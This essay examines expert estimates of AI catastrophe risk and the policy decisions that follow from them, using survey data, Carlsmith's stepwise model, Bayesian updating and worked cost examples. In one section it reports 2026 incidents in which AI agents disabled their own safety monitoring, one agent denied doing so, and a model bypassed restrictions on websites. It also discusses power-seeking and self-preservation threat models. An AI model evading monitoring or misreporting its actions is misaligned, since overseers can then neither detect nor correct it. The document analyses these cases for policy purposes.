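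The newest large source is a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers May and June 2026, defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of AI causing this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow, meaning that AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans across mental and physical tasks by 2030. The institute's summary doesn't give the number of experts who answered or the share of those invited who took part.

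The figures in the table measure different things. The last row comes from 59 people who attended an invitation-only meeting about existential risk and agreed to share their answers.

| Group | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Same | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
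| AI researchers, 2023 | Same, because people can't control AI | None | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Same | 2100 | 10% |
| Meeting attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

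The 2023 survey and the 2026 panel cover different outcomes. The survey would count an AI takeover that killed nobody, which the panel would not. An AI-made pandemic that killed 15% of humanity would count in the panel but probably not in the survey. The high figure in the last row is unsurprising, because people who think the risk is small rarely choose careers reducing it.

A median also doesn't show how unsure each person is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts, across all subjects, came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even the organisers can misread the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first presented the results of one question as plain probabilities, although panelists had been predicting the views of others.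 The institute then corrected the report.

### Why experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses (about 10%). He measured respondents' agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with ideas from AI safety research, but didn't report their probabilities of catastrophe.

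The answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

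Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field then gave respondents one of four short readings, ranging from a textbook author's warning to a neutral magazine article, and found no clear change in their views.

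Unfamiliarity looks even less important in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, for which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together. The concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. A large gap remained even though the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well. The two groups weighed the same considerations differently, as people with different priors do.

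### Multiplying the steps

One way to make an estimate easier to examine is to divide it into steps, as Rasmussen's team did with reactor accidents. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk that AI systems seeking power would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

- Building AI systems that plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable: 65%.
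- People have strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
- Making systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than making attractive ones that do: 40%.
- Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage: 65%.
- The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power: 40%.
- This outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Dividing the estimate into steps makes it easy to see where a critic disagrees, but the probability given to each step is still a judgment. The steps in *The Economics of p(doom)* add even less evidence, because the component probabilities in its illustrative scenarios were chosen to match totals that well-known experts had already given.

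The result also depends on how an analyst averages uncertainty. Suppose one adviser gives each of the six steps 80% and another gives each 30%. The first adviser's total is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, and the second's is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. There are at least three ways to combine them:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the two totals | 13% |
| Average the advisers at each step, then multiply | 2.8% |
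| Multiply the two totals and take the square root | 1.4% |

If the analyst thinks one adviser is right about everything, and has no idea which, the laws of probability give 13%. The second method is correct only if being right about one step is no sign of being right about the next, which seems unlikely given how strongly Field's respondents clustered into two outlooks. The third method, which also produced the figure for the three control rods, gives a compromise between the two opinions rather than the probability that someone torn equally between them should hold. A headline number reported without its method can therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly ten, even if nobody disputes the inputs.

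### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not use any of these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

A forecaster can estimate a probability by generalising from similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing like extinction caused by AI has happened before. Forecasters have tried comparing it with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither comparison helps anyone judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they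 have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has an equally good model of technological progress and politics.

That leaves judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They note that in the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' upper-quartile estimate was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate. They also suspect that the estimates are biased upward, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

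They argue that a government can't legitimately restrict what people may do without giving reasons those people can examine, and "an expert feels 10% sure" isn't such a reason. They don't object to probabilities for unique events in principle, or to forecasts of AI's economic effects. Their argument is close to Elster's objection to the political scientist's figure for Norway. It is a good argument against publishing survey medians without explanation, but it applies less well to an estimate like Carlsmith's, in which a citizen can dispute each step.

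### Can anyone measure the skill?

A forecaster who can't explain her judgment could still point to her record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show whether she exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she never reports less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The question is how many forecasts it would take to show that F is better.

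Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. F and G differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below 0.01. F scores better on those by 0.0025 on average, so her advantage over all events is only 0.000025. Luck affects the scores far more. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the typical error in an average over N forecasts is the square root of 0.1/N, which falls to 0.000025 when N is 160 million. They conclude that telling F from G would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts. It would take about a trillion with squared error, the score that Friedman and colleagues used.

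But this calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events, so chance variation in their scores doesn't cancel out. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is above 1%, and those questions add no noise to the comparison. With the other assumptions unchanged, about 100,000 questions would then be enough for 95% confidence. F and G would agree on nearly all of these, so if the organisers asked only about events with a true probability below 1%, they would need roughly 1,100.

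A larger exaggeration is even easier to detect. Suppose G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. If none happens, that counts against her forecasts, because they imply only about a 5% chance of that result. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that such exaggeration is "empirically undetectable" is therefore wrong as a general statement, although ordinary tournaments include too few such questions to detect it.

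Their objection about similarity still holds. Someone who does well on 300 questions about rare floods and bankruptcies has shown that she handles small probabilities sensibly, but not that she understands AI.

They also claim that scoring rules reward a forecaster for reporting the high end of her range, because she receives an infinite penalty if she gives zero probability to something that happens. In a footnote they say, more exactly, that the incentive is to report the mean of the range. If she gives equal weight to 1% and to one in a million, her best report is about 0.5%. This is far above her lower figure, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is the probability she should use to calculate expected utility.

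### Replies

Molly Hickman, who worked at the Forecasting Research Institute and then at the forecasting site Metaculus, defended using numbers, arguing that the alternative is words like "negligible", which people interpret very differently. She added that nuclear escalation has hardly any precedents either, yet analysts still learn something by asking how particular events would change its probability.

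Her example of two people discussing AI is a better argument than she seems to have intended. The first person puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after an AI-supported cyberattack that cut off power across the United States for a day. The same person gives that attack a probability of 1%. The probability that the attack happens and extinction follows is then 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's estimate of the total risk. Nobody could have found this contradiction if the person had only called the risk "tiny".

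Hickman's best real example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus users put its probability at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still predicting in print that Russia wouldn't invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that a crowd can combine scattered evidence about an unusual event, but these forecasters could follow troop movements and learned the outcome within weeks. Nobody has comparable evidence about forecasts for 2100. Hickman also wants to track who is repeatedly surprised by the pace of AI. That would identify people who understand the technology poorly, but someone could predict its progress well and still misjudge whether it will kill anyone.

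A reader of the essay made a simpler objection, that the unreliability of risk estimates is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know which way a restriction would change it. They argue elsewhere that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit people's freedom. This is a respectable political principle, but it only determines who has to justify a policy, and doesn't make a low estimate more reliable than a high one.

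Another reader noticed that "the probability of AI catastrophe" leaves unclear what people are assumed to do to prevent it. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. Two forecasters who agree about the technology may therefore give different probabilities because only one expects governments to intervene. Estimates that assume a stated scenario, like those for slow and rapid progress, partly avoid this problem.

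### The 2026 incidents as evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that, unlike asteroid risk, AI risk offers little evidence that could change anyone's beliefs. Few people changed their beliefs in the tournament or after Field's readings, which supports the claim. But both exposed people to arguments rather than new evidence, and some new evidence arrived in 2026.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reported two more cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied having done so. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that its model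 Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

These incidents bear on a disagreement in Field's survey, where 35% of respondents agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. An agent that weakens its own monitoring is some evidence against this, because people can't turn off a system in time if they don't know it's misbehaving. It is much weaker evidence that AI will cause extinction, because OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence in finishing a task, Anthropic called the effects minimal, and both companies discovered the behaviour.

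Bayes' theorem shows how far such evidence should move people. Suppose incidents like these are twice as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as they are if it isn't. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration should then raise their estimate from 0.12% to 0.24%, and the concerned group should raise theirs from 20% to 33%. For the sceptics to reach 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. A few contained incidents are much weaker evidence than that.

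The claim that little evidence could change anyone's estimate is therefore too strong, but it is nearly true that little evidence could narrow the gap between the two camps. The pace of AI progress is also evidence. Someone who gives catastrophe a 2% chance if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and considers both equally likely, has an overall estimate of 6%. By 2030 she will know how fast progress has been, so her estimate will have changed a good deal, to 2% or 10%, but by less than a factor of four. It is unknown whether real experts have changed their estimates since the incidents, because the 2026 panel on catastrophe closed on 10 June, months before most of the disclosures.

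### How much is for routes nobody has imagined?

Survey respondents usually give one number for AI catastrophe, which covers both the routes they can describe and any they can't. Participants in the 2022 tournament wrote about engineered viruses, nuclear war and self-replicating machines, but they didn't say how much of their probability they assigned to other routes. Grace and colleagues gave researchers a list of eleven worrying AI scenarios and let them add an "other" item. Only 115 of the roughly 1,345 who considered the list did so. People may have skipped it to save time, but the result fits the German urn experiment, in which hardly anyone left any probability for a new prize.

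The tournament gives only a rough clue about unlisted causes of disaster in general, because forecasters' medians for separate causes need not add up to their median for the total. Superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was 1%. Their medians for AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens were 0.38%, 0.074% and 0.01%, which add up to less than half of that. For catastrophes that kill over 10% of humanity, Hadshar gives a median of 9.05%, of which AI and nuclear war would account for about 6 points, leaving 3 for pandemics and everything else. But if three forecasters each give 3% to a different cause and nothing to the other two, the median for every cause is zero, while the median total is 3%. Gaps like these could therefore arise even if no forecaster gave any probability to unlisted causes.

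Carlsmith's product covers only the risk from power-seeking AI. An estimate of the total risk from AI would also have to include other routes to catastrophe, such as a pandemic that someone engineers with AI's help, and routes nobody has thought of.

Unimagined routes to extinction are in one respect easier to handle than the solvent's third harm. The outcome is already named, like the loss of a rocket, so people can discuss how bad it would be without knowing its cause. They may also have general reasons to expect it. A beginner can be confident of losing to a chess computer without predicting any of its moves, and some researchers reason the same way about an AI much more capable than people. But the beginner's confidence comes from thousands of games that people have lost to computers, and there is no similar record of contests between humanity and an AI. The comparison can therefore justify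 giving the catch-all some probability, but it doesn't indicate how much.

Researchers could at least find out how much probability people give to unnamed routes. They could ask half of a sample for the total probability of catastrophe, and the other half for the probability of each named route and of "any other". If naming routes inflates estimates, as the 2023 survey suggests, the second group's figures would add up to more than the first group's total. The breakdown also matters because two people who both say 5% may need different evidence to change their minds. Better control over DNA synthesis should lower the estimate of someone worried only about engineered viruses, but it should hardly change the estimate of someone whose 5% is entirely for routes nobody has imagined.

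## AI policy calculated with one probability and with a range

Suppose a government must decide whether to require a safeguard on advanced AI, such as outside tests of every new model. An AI catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. The safeguard costs 20 units and halves the probability of catastrophe. These figures are invented, and no real safeguard has such a simple effect, but they make it easy to see when a probability changes the decision.

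### One number, then a range

If the probability of catastrophe is p, the government expects to lose 1,000p units without the safeguard and 20 + 500p with it. These losses are equal when p is 4%. An official who uses 3%, the AI experts' median in the 2022 tournament, rejects the safeguard because she expects a loss of 35 units with it and 30 without it. If she uses the 5% from the 2023 survey of researchers, she adopts it because she expects a loss of 45 units with it and 50 without it.

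But if the official thinks each of the tournament's experts is equally likely to be right, she should use the mean of their estimates rather than the median. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, which alone puts the mean at 3% or higher, and the other estimates raise that minimum to about 3.8%. The mean would be that low only if all the experts in each quarter gave the lowest figure possible, so it is almost certainly above 4%. She would therefore reject the safeguard if she used the median, but very probably adopt it if she used the mean.

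Now suppose she doubts that the evidence supports any single number. She uses a range from 0.25% to 12%, which covers the middle half of the experts' estimates. Her expected losses are:

| | If the probability is 0.25% | If it is 12% |
|---|---|---|
| **No safeguard** | 2.5 | 120 |
| **Safeguard** | 21.25 | 80 |

Under the worst-expectation rule she adopts the safeguard, because its highest expected loss is 80, compared with 120 for doing nothing. If she considers only the lowest probability in the range, she rejects it, because doing nothing has an expected loss of 2.5, compared with 21.25 for the safeguard. E-admissibility permits either choice, since doing nothing is best below 4% and the safeguard is best above it.

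She could try to reduce the range to one number, but the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of the two ends is 6.1%, which is high enough to favour the safeguard, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1.7%, which is too low. The ordinary average suits someone who gives the two ends equal weight, but having a range doesn't imply that she does.

Officials who use a single number can argue over whether the evidence supports 3% or 5%, but if they use a range, they can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the safeguard because one of them is more cautious. That dispute is about the decision rule, which forecasters have no special authority to settle. A Bayesian may reply that the cautious official is acting like someone who believes 12%. She does make the same choice here as that person would, but she doesn't believe 12%, and more evidence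 for a lower figure won't change her decision unless it also lowers the top of her range.

### A safeguard with its own dangers

A safeguard against AI could also cause a disaster. For example, strict rules might hold back careful developers and let careless ones take the lead, or concentrate control of AI in a few hands. Suppose the safeguard has a 0 to 5% chance of causing a disaster as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. Its worst expected loss is then 20 + 60 + 50 = 130 units (ignoring the small chance that both disasters happen). Doing nothing still has a worst expected loss of 120, so under the worst-expectation rule the official now rejects the safeguard.

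Precaution therefore no longer favours one side. An official who fears AI and an official who fears regulation can both appeal to it, and which of them the cautious rule supports depends on a few percentage points. In this example, the result changes when the top of the safeguard's own range passes 4%, and hardly anyone could say with confidence whether the top should be 3% or 5%.

The result also depends on how the two risks are related. The total of 130 combines the worst assumption about AI with the worst assumption about the safeguard. But suppose the official thinks the safeguard is most dangerous where AI is least dangerous, with the safeguard's risk falling steadily from 5% to 0 as the risk from AI rises from 0.25% to 12%. The safeguard's expected loss is about 71 units at one end and 80 at the other. Both are below 120, so she adopts it. The range for each risk is the same as before,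 so she also needs to know which combinations are possible.

Many arguments about restricting AI, including DiGiovanni's doubts about a pause in development, concern this second risk more than the first. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI could make things much worse. The surveys of AI catastrophe don't show how likely that is, because their questions are about the danger from AI, not from any particular policy.

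### Break-even analysis

Sunstein recommends that regulators who can't choose a probability first find out whether they need one. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it, even if they can't say which part of that range is most likely. Similarly, if a technology would do $500 million of harm and bring benefits of at least $600 million, banning it would be a mistake.

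Halving the risk with the AI safeguard is worth 1.25 units if the probability of catastrophe is 0.25% and 60 units if it is 12%. The government should therefore adopt the safeguard if it costs less than 1.25 units and reject it if it costs more than 60, wherever in the range the probability lies. At a cost of 20, break-even analysis can't settle the matter, but it shows that officials need to know only whether the probability is above 4%.

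Sunstein accepts that the method fails when both costs and benefits could be almost anything. On AI, he warns that eliminating every worst case would mean giving up extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. But he also thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the odds of a real catastrophe are unknown and waiting would be imprudent. Outside testing can fit both positions because it leaves most of the gains intact, but a long ban is harder to reconcile with them.

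Farber's *Uncertainty* (2012) offers a rule for the cases that break-even analysis leaves open. Officials choose the best and worst cases that are plausible enough to consider, then decide how much weight, α, to give the worst. This "α-precautionary principle" is the Hurwicz mixture with α as the weight on the worst case instead of the best. In the original example, where the safeguard has no dangers of its own, the official adopts it if α is above about 0.32.

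Farber wants precaution to cover lost benefits as well as disasters. Suppose the safeguard also delays medical advances worth 50 units, but only in the hopeful case, where AI turns out to be safe and useful. The official then adopts the safeguard only if α is above about 0.63. Farber suggests that a central office could set benchmark values for α so that agencies apply similar degrees of caution. He thinks a politician can understand the choice of α more easily than a technical dispute over probability distributions, which seems right. But officials also have to decide which cases are plausible. If they lowered the top of the AI range from 12% to 6%, the α needed in the original example would rise from 0.32 to 0.65, so whoever chooses the range has considerable influence over the result.

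### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

Expected utility can also be used to set a budget. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the fact that US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

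How much to spend on reducing a risk depends on how much the spending would reduce it, as well as on the value of avoiding it. Jones assumes that there is a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years and that unlimited spending could remove only half of that risk. He also assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, with each further dollar achieving less than the one before. He then finds the level of spending at which another dollar would do equal good whether it was spent on reducing the risk or consumed.

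On these assumptions, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. These figures count only people alive today. If Jones also counts one future generation the size of the present population, the best budget rises to 29.5% of GDP.

The answer is very sensitive to the probability, as the table shows. The figures for 0.25% and 12% come from solving his equation with everything else unchanged.

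| Extinction risk without spending | Best budget, as a share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.25% | About 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 12% | About 41% |

The tournament's range covers the period to 2100, not a single decade, so a finance minister couldn't put it directly into Jones's model. But if she were equally unsure about the next ten years, the model would support anything from a modest research programme to something like a war economy. An estimate of 1% doesn't justify spending 15.8% of GDP unless she has reason to prefer it to 0.25%.

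Jones deals with this by running the model 10 million times with different assumptions. He draws the extinction risk evenly from 0 to 2%, and also varies the value of life, the time available, and how well spending works. The best budget averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs and zero in about 33%. In the zero-spending runs, the risk tends to be small or spending does little to reduce it.

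This is useful evidence that the case for spending doesn't depend on one precise set of inputs. However, the 8.1% figure averages budgets that are each best for someone who already knows the risk and how effective the spending is. A government has to choose one budget without knowing which run resembles the real world, so it should compare the expected results of each possible budget across all the runs. The best one could be higher or lower than 8.1%. The average also depends heavily on the choice of an even spread from 0 to 2%. When Jones extends the spread to 10%, the average rises to 20.7%.

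The weakest input is probably the effectiveness of spending, since nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. If spending a year's GDP removed only 20% of the removable risk instead of half, the best budget would drop from 15.8% to 7.2%. Jones's model also assumes spending can never increase the risk, so it can't represent a safeguard with dangers of its own.

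*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, even with the lowest estimates among AI experts, a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk. But the model compares risky AI with AI that is certain to be safe, so it shows how much complete safety would be worth if a government could buy it. On its own, the calculation can't establish the paper's conclusion that governments are underspending by a colossal amount, because it leaves out how much the spending would reduce the risk.

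### Joining invented scenarios to estimates

A government could also try to improve the number itself. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a method based on a US programme for terrorism insurance. In one exercise, the programme asked insurers to imagine a car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium. It specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, and asked them to estimate their losses. The insurers could do this even though no such attack has happened.

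For AI, one team would write detailed stories of possible catastrophes. Separate insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each event is and how much damage it would do. An agency would add these figures to those for past disasters, publish the result, and commission the next story. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a cheap nerve agent and leaves traces of it on seats in the New York subway.

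The gain comes from harms that an analyst would otherwise overlook. Suppose an invented event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause a loss of 500 units, so it adds 0.5 units to the expected annual loss. An analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of it on her own will, on average, count 0.1 units and miss 0.4. In the basic model, an analyst who doesn't use such stories always underestimates the total.

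That result depends on the underwriters' mistakes cancelling out. The marbles experiment and the 2023 survey both suggest that people consider a possibility more probable once someone has named it, so a long series of frightening stories could push the total too high. Carpenter and colleagues also worry about this, and consider what happens if a vivid story leads a regulator to ban something for no good reason. They propose keeping the writers and the underwriters apart, so that the underwriters can read each story sceptically and give it a low probability. This would help if the underwriters were calmer than the writers, but not if both groups shared their fears.

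It is also hard to get a useful probability from a very detailed story. The chance that someone will poison those particular trains on a particular February morning is almost zero, so the underwriters have to estimate the probability of the whole class of similar attacks and judge which details define that class. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear which parts of a story are sufficient for an estimate.

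The method also leaves out events that have never happened and that nobody has yet described. Carpenter and colleagues concede that an analyst who has been through this process may become overconfident and underestimate the risk from events not yet imagined. Leaving these events out can change a decision. Suppose the stories written so far add up to a 2% chance of catastrophe, and the safeguard would halve the risk from every route, imagined or not. The government should then adopt it only if it thinks unimagined routes add at least another 2 percentage points. Underwriters can't supply that figure, though the agency could record how often new rounds of stories raise the total, and by how much.

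The stories can be useful even if their probabilities are poorly estimated, because they show where someone could intervene. In the subway example, developers could monitor their systems for requests to design cheap, lethal molecules, and security agencies could check laboratories for the necessary materials. An official may be able to judge such a step cheap and sensible without knowing whether the chance of the attack is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

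### Planning under deep uncertainty

Some planners try to avoid forecasts altogether. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) contrasts the usual approach of predicting and then acting with robust decision making, in which analysts test each plan against hundreds of plausible futures to see where it fails. People may fail to act because they never agree on a prediction, or they may trust one that proves wrong. British officials ranked pandemic influenza at the top of their risk register from 2008 to 2020, but they hadn't prepared for a virus that people without symptoms can spread, such as the one that causes Covid-19.

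Testing the safeguard this way would show that it is worth its cost only where the probability of catastrophe exceeds 4%. This is useful to know, and it doesn't require anyone to say how likely those futures are. The share of futures in which the safeguard succeeds is a poor guide to its chance of success, because that share depends on how analysts space the probabilities they test, the same problem as in van Fraassen's cube factory. If they test probabilities at equal steps from 0.25% to 12%, the safeguard succeeds in about 68% of the futures. If each probability is instead a fixed multiple of the one before, it succeeds in only about 28%.

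Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, apply the idea to what governments should be able to do in an emergency. They consider loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. For each threat, they choose scenarios that differ as much as possible in a few respects, such as whether the harm is intended. They then judge whether a government capability, such as restricting a deployed model, would be useful, available in time, and free of serious side effects.

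A government can use different decision rules to turn these ratings into priorities. It might favour capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, those that have no substitute, or those needed in the worst cases. In a pilot, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of the scenarios, while containing a deployed model ranked first with 32%.

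If most rules give similar rankings, officials can agree on what to do before they agree about probability or caution. That would be useful, but the evidence is thin. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities it identified, with at most two ratings each, and describes the results as illustrative. The rankings also give every scenario equal weight. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of 15 US planning scenarios once concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. They choose scenarios that systematically cover a stated set of differences, which makes such a bias easier to see, although they admit that it may be impossible to avoid.

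### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are on balance helpful "even if the risk is negligible". In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they warn that expected-utility calculations let an unreliable probability justify drastic measures because the harm is so large. In the worked example, if the catastrophe's harm is a million units instead of 1,000, perhaps because the official counts future generations, the break-even probability falls from 4% to 0.004%, and the whole range from 0.25% to 12% favours the safeguard. But the same multiplication applies to the safeguard's own dangers. If it might cause an equally large disaster, its cost of 20 units hardly matters, and the official has to judge whether it prevents more risk than it creates.

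Better computer security might meet Narayanan and Kapoor's test. Suppose it costs 5 units, prevents 6 units of ordinary cybercrime, and reduces the probability of an AI catastrophe by a tenth. The table compares it with the original safeguard, which has no dangers of its own:

| Expected loss | At 0.25% | At 3% | At 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 2.5 | 30 | 120 |
| **Better security** | 1.25 | 26 | 107 |
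| **Safeguard** | 21.25 | 35 | 80 |
| **Both** | about 20.1 | 32.5 | 73 |

Better security is preferable to doing nothing at every probability, and combining it with the safeguard is always preferable to the safeguard alone. Officials with very different estimates should therefore agree to improve security. They would still disagree about whether to add the safeguard. Because better security has already removed some of the risk, the safeguard is now worth its cost only if the probability is above about 4.4%.

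A reader of the essay asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Better security helps at 12%, but it leaves an expected loss of 107 units when the government could reduce this to 73. It is a good policy at every probability, but it is not enough if the risk is high. A government that adopts only policies that are worthwhile when the risk is negligible is in effect deciding by the lowest probability in its range. The worst-expectation rule has the opposite bias, and Narayanan and Kapoor need a reason to prefer their own rule. Their political principle about restricting freedom supports a high standard for bans, but it is a weaker objection to public spending or to light requirements such as reporting accidents.

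In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks and treat reducing uncertainty as an important goal in itself. Resilience would help at every level of risk, but only if someone pays for it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* continues the argument in 2026. It opposes restrictions on which models companies may release, but acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

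AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that governments can set apart a category of "speculative risk" and give it a low priority. The worked example partly supports this objection. Calling a risk speculative means that the evidence for it is weak, and weak evidence is compatible with a probability above or below 4%. Weak evidence may still be a good reason to spend money on finding out more.

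The value of further information depends on the decision rule. Suppose the official thinks 0.25% and 12% are equally likely to be right. Without further evidence, she adopts the original safeguard and expects to lose about 50.6 units. If she could learn from a study which figure is right, she would adopt the safeguard only if it was 12%, and her expected loss before seeing the result would be about 41.3. The study is therefore worth up to 9.4 units to her, nearly half the cost of the safeguard. Under the worst-expectation rule the study is worth nothing, because her worst expected loss is 80 whether or not she has it. A cautious official who wants to reduce uncertainty therefore needs a reason other than this rule.

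### Which measures in 2026 need a probability

Most of the measures that developers and governments now use don't require an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have policies that require them to add protections to a model or hold it back if tests show that it has a dangerous capability. Mengesha and colleagues compare such tests to tripwires. A developer can commit to act when a model can help make a biological weapon, without first deciding whether the risk of catastrophe is 0.25% or 12%.

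Setting a tripwire still requires someone to make a judgment about risk. Developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. The companies also consider whether holding back would achieve anything. According to Mengesha, Anthropic has noted that it may lower a required safeguard if another developer passes the same capability threshold without that safeguard. This makes sense if the safeguard would no longer reduce the total risk, but it means one careless company could weaken the protections at several others.

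British crisis planning includes both kinds of measure. In 2026 the government assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities, which it could do without a probability for any particular disaster. But its National Security Risk Assessment excludes risks that officials consider less likely than 1 in 100,000 per year, as well as emerging risks more than two years away. The low end of the tournament's range, 0.25% by 2100, is roughly 1 in 30,000 per year, so even a fairly sceptical expert's estimate wouldn't exclude AI catastrophe as too unlikely, though the two-year limit could. A rule that requires a number can even make officials treat a risk they can't measure as if it were zero. Farber reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements because it couldn't quantify the risk.

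A numerical limit on the risk from each AI model would depend even more directly on a probability. Suppose a law forbids any model with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and assessors can say only that the chance is between 0.25% and 12%. They can't tell whether the model is legal unless the law specifies which end of the range counts, because the upper end is above the limit and the lower end is below it.

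Some developers' policies also provide for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. It can consist entirely of reasons and test results, without any probability. This meets Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a justification that other people can examine. But Ord and his colleagues' correction for flawed arguments applies here too. If a reviewer thinks the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a 12% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is at least 1.2%. She could accept that figure if the benefits were large enough, but adding detail to the safety case would lower it only by making a flaw less likely or less dangerous.

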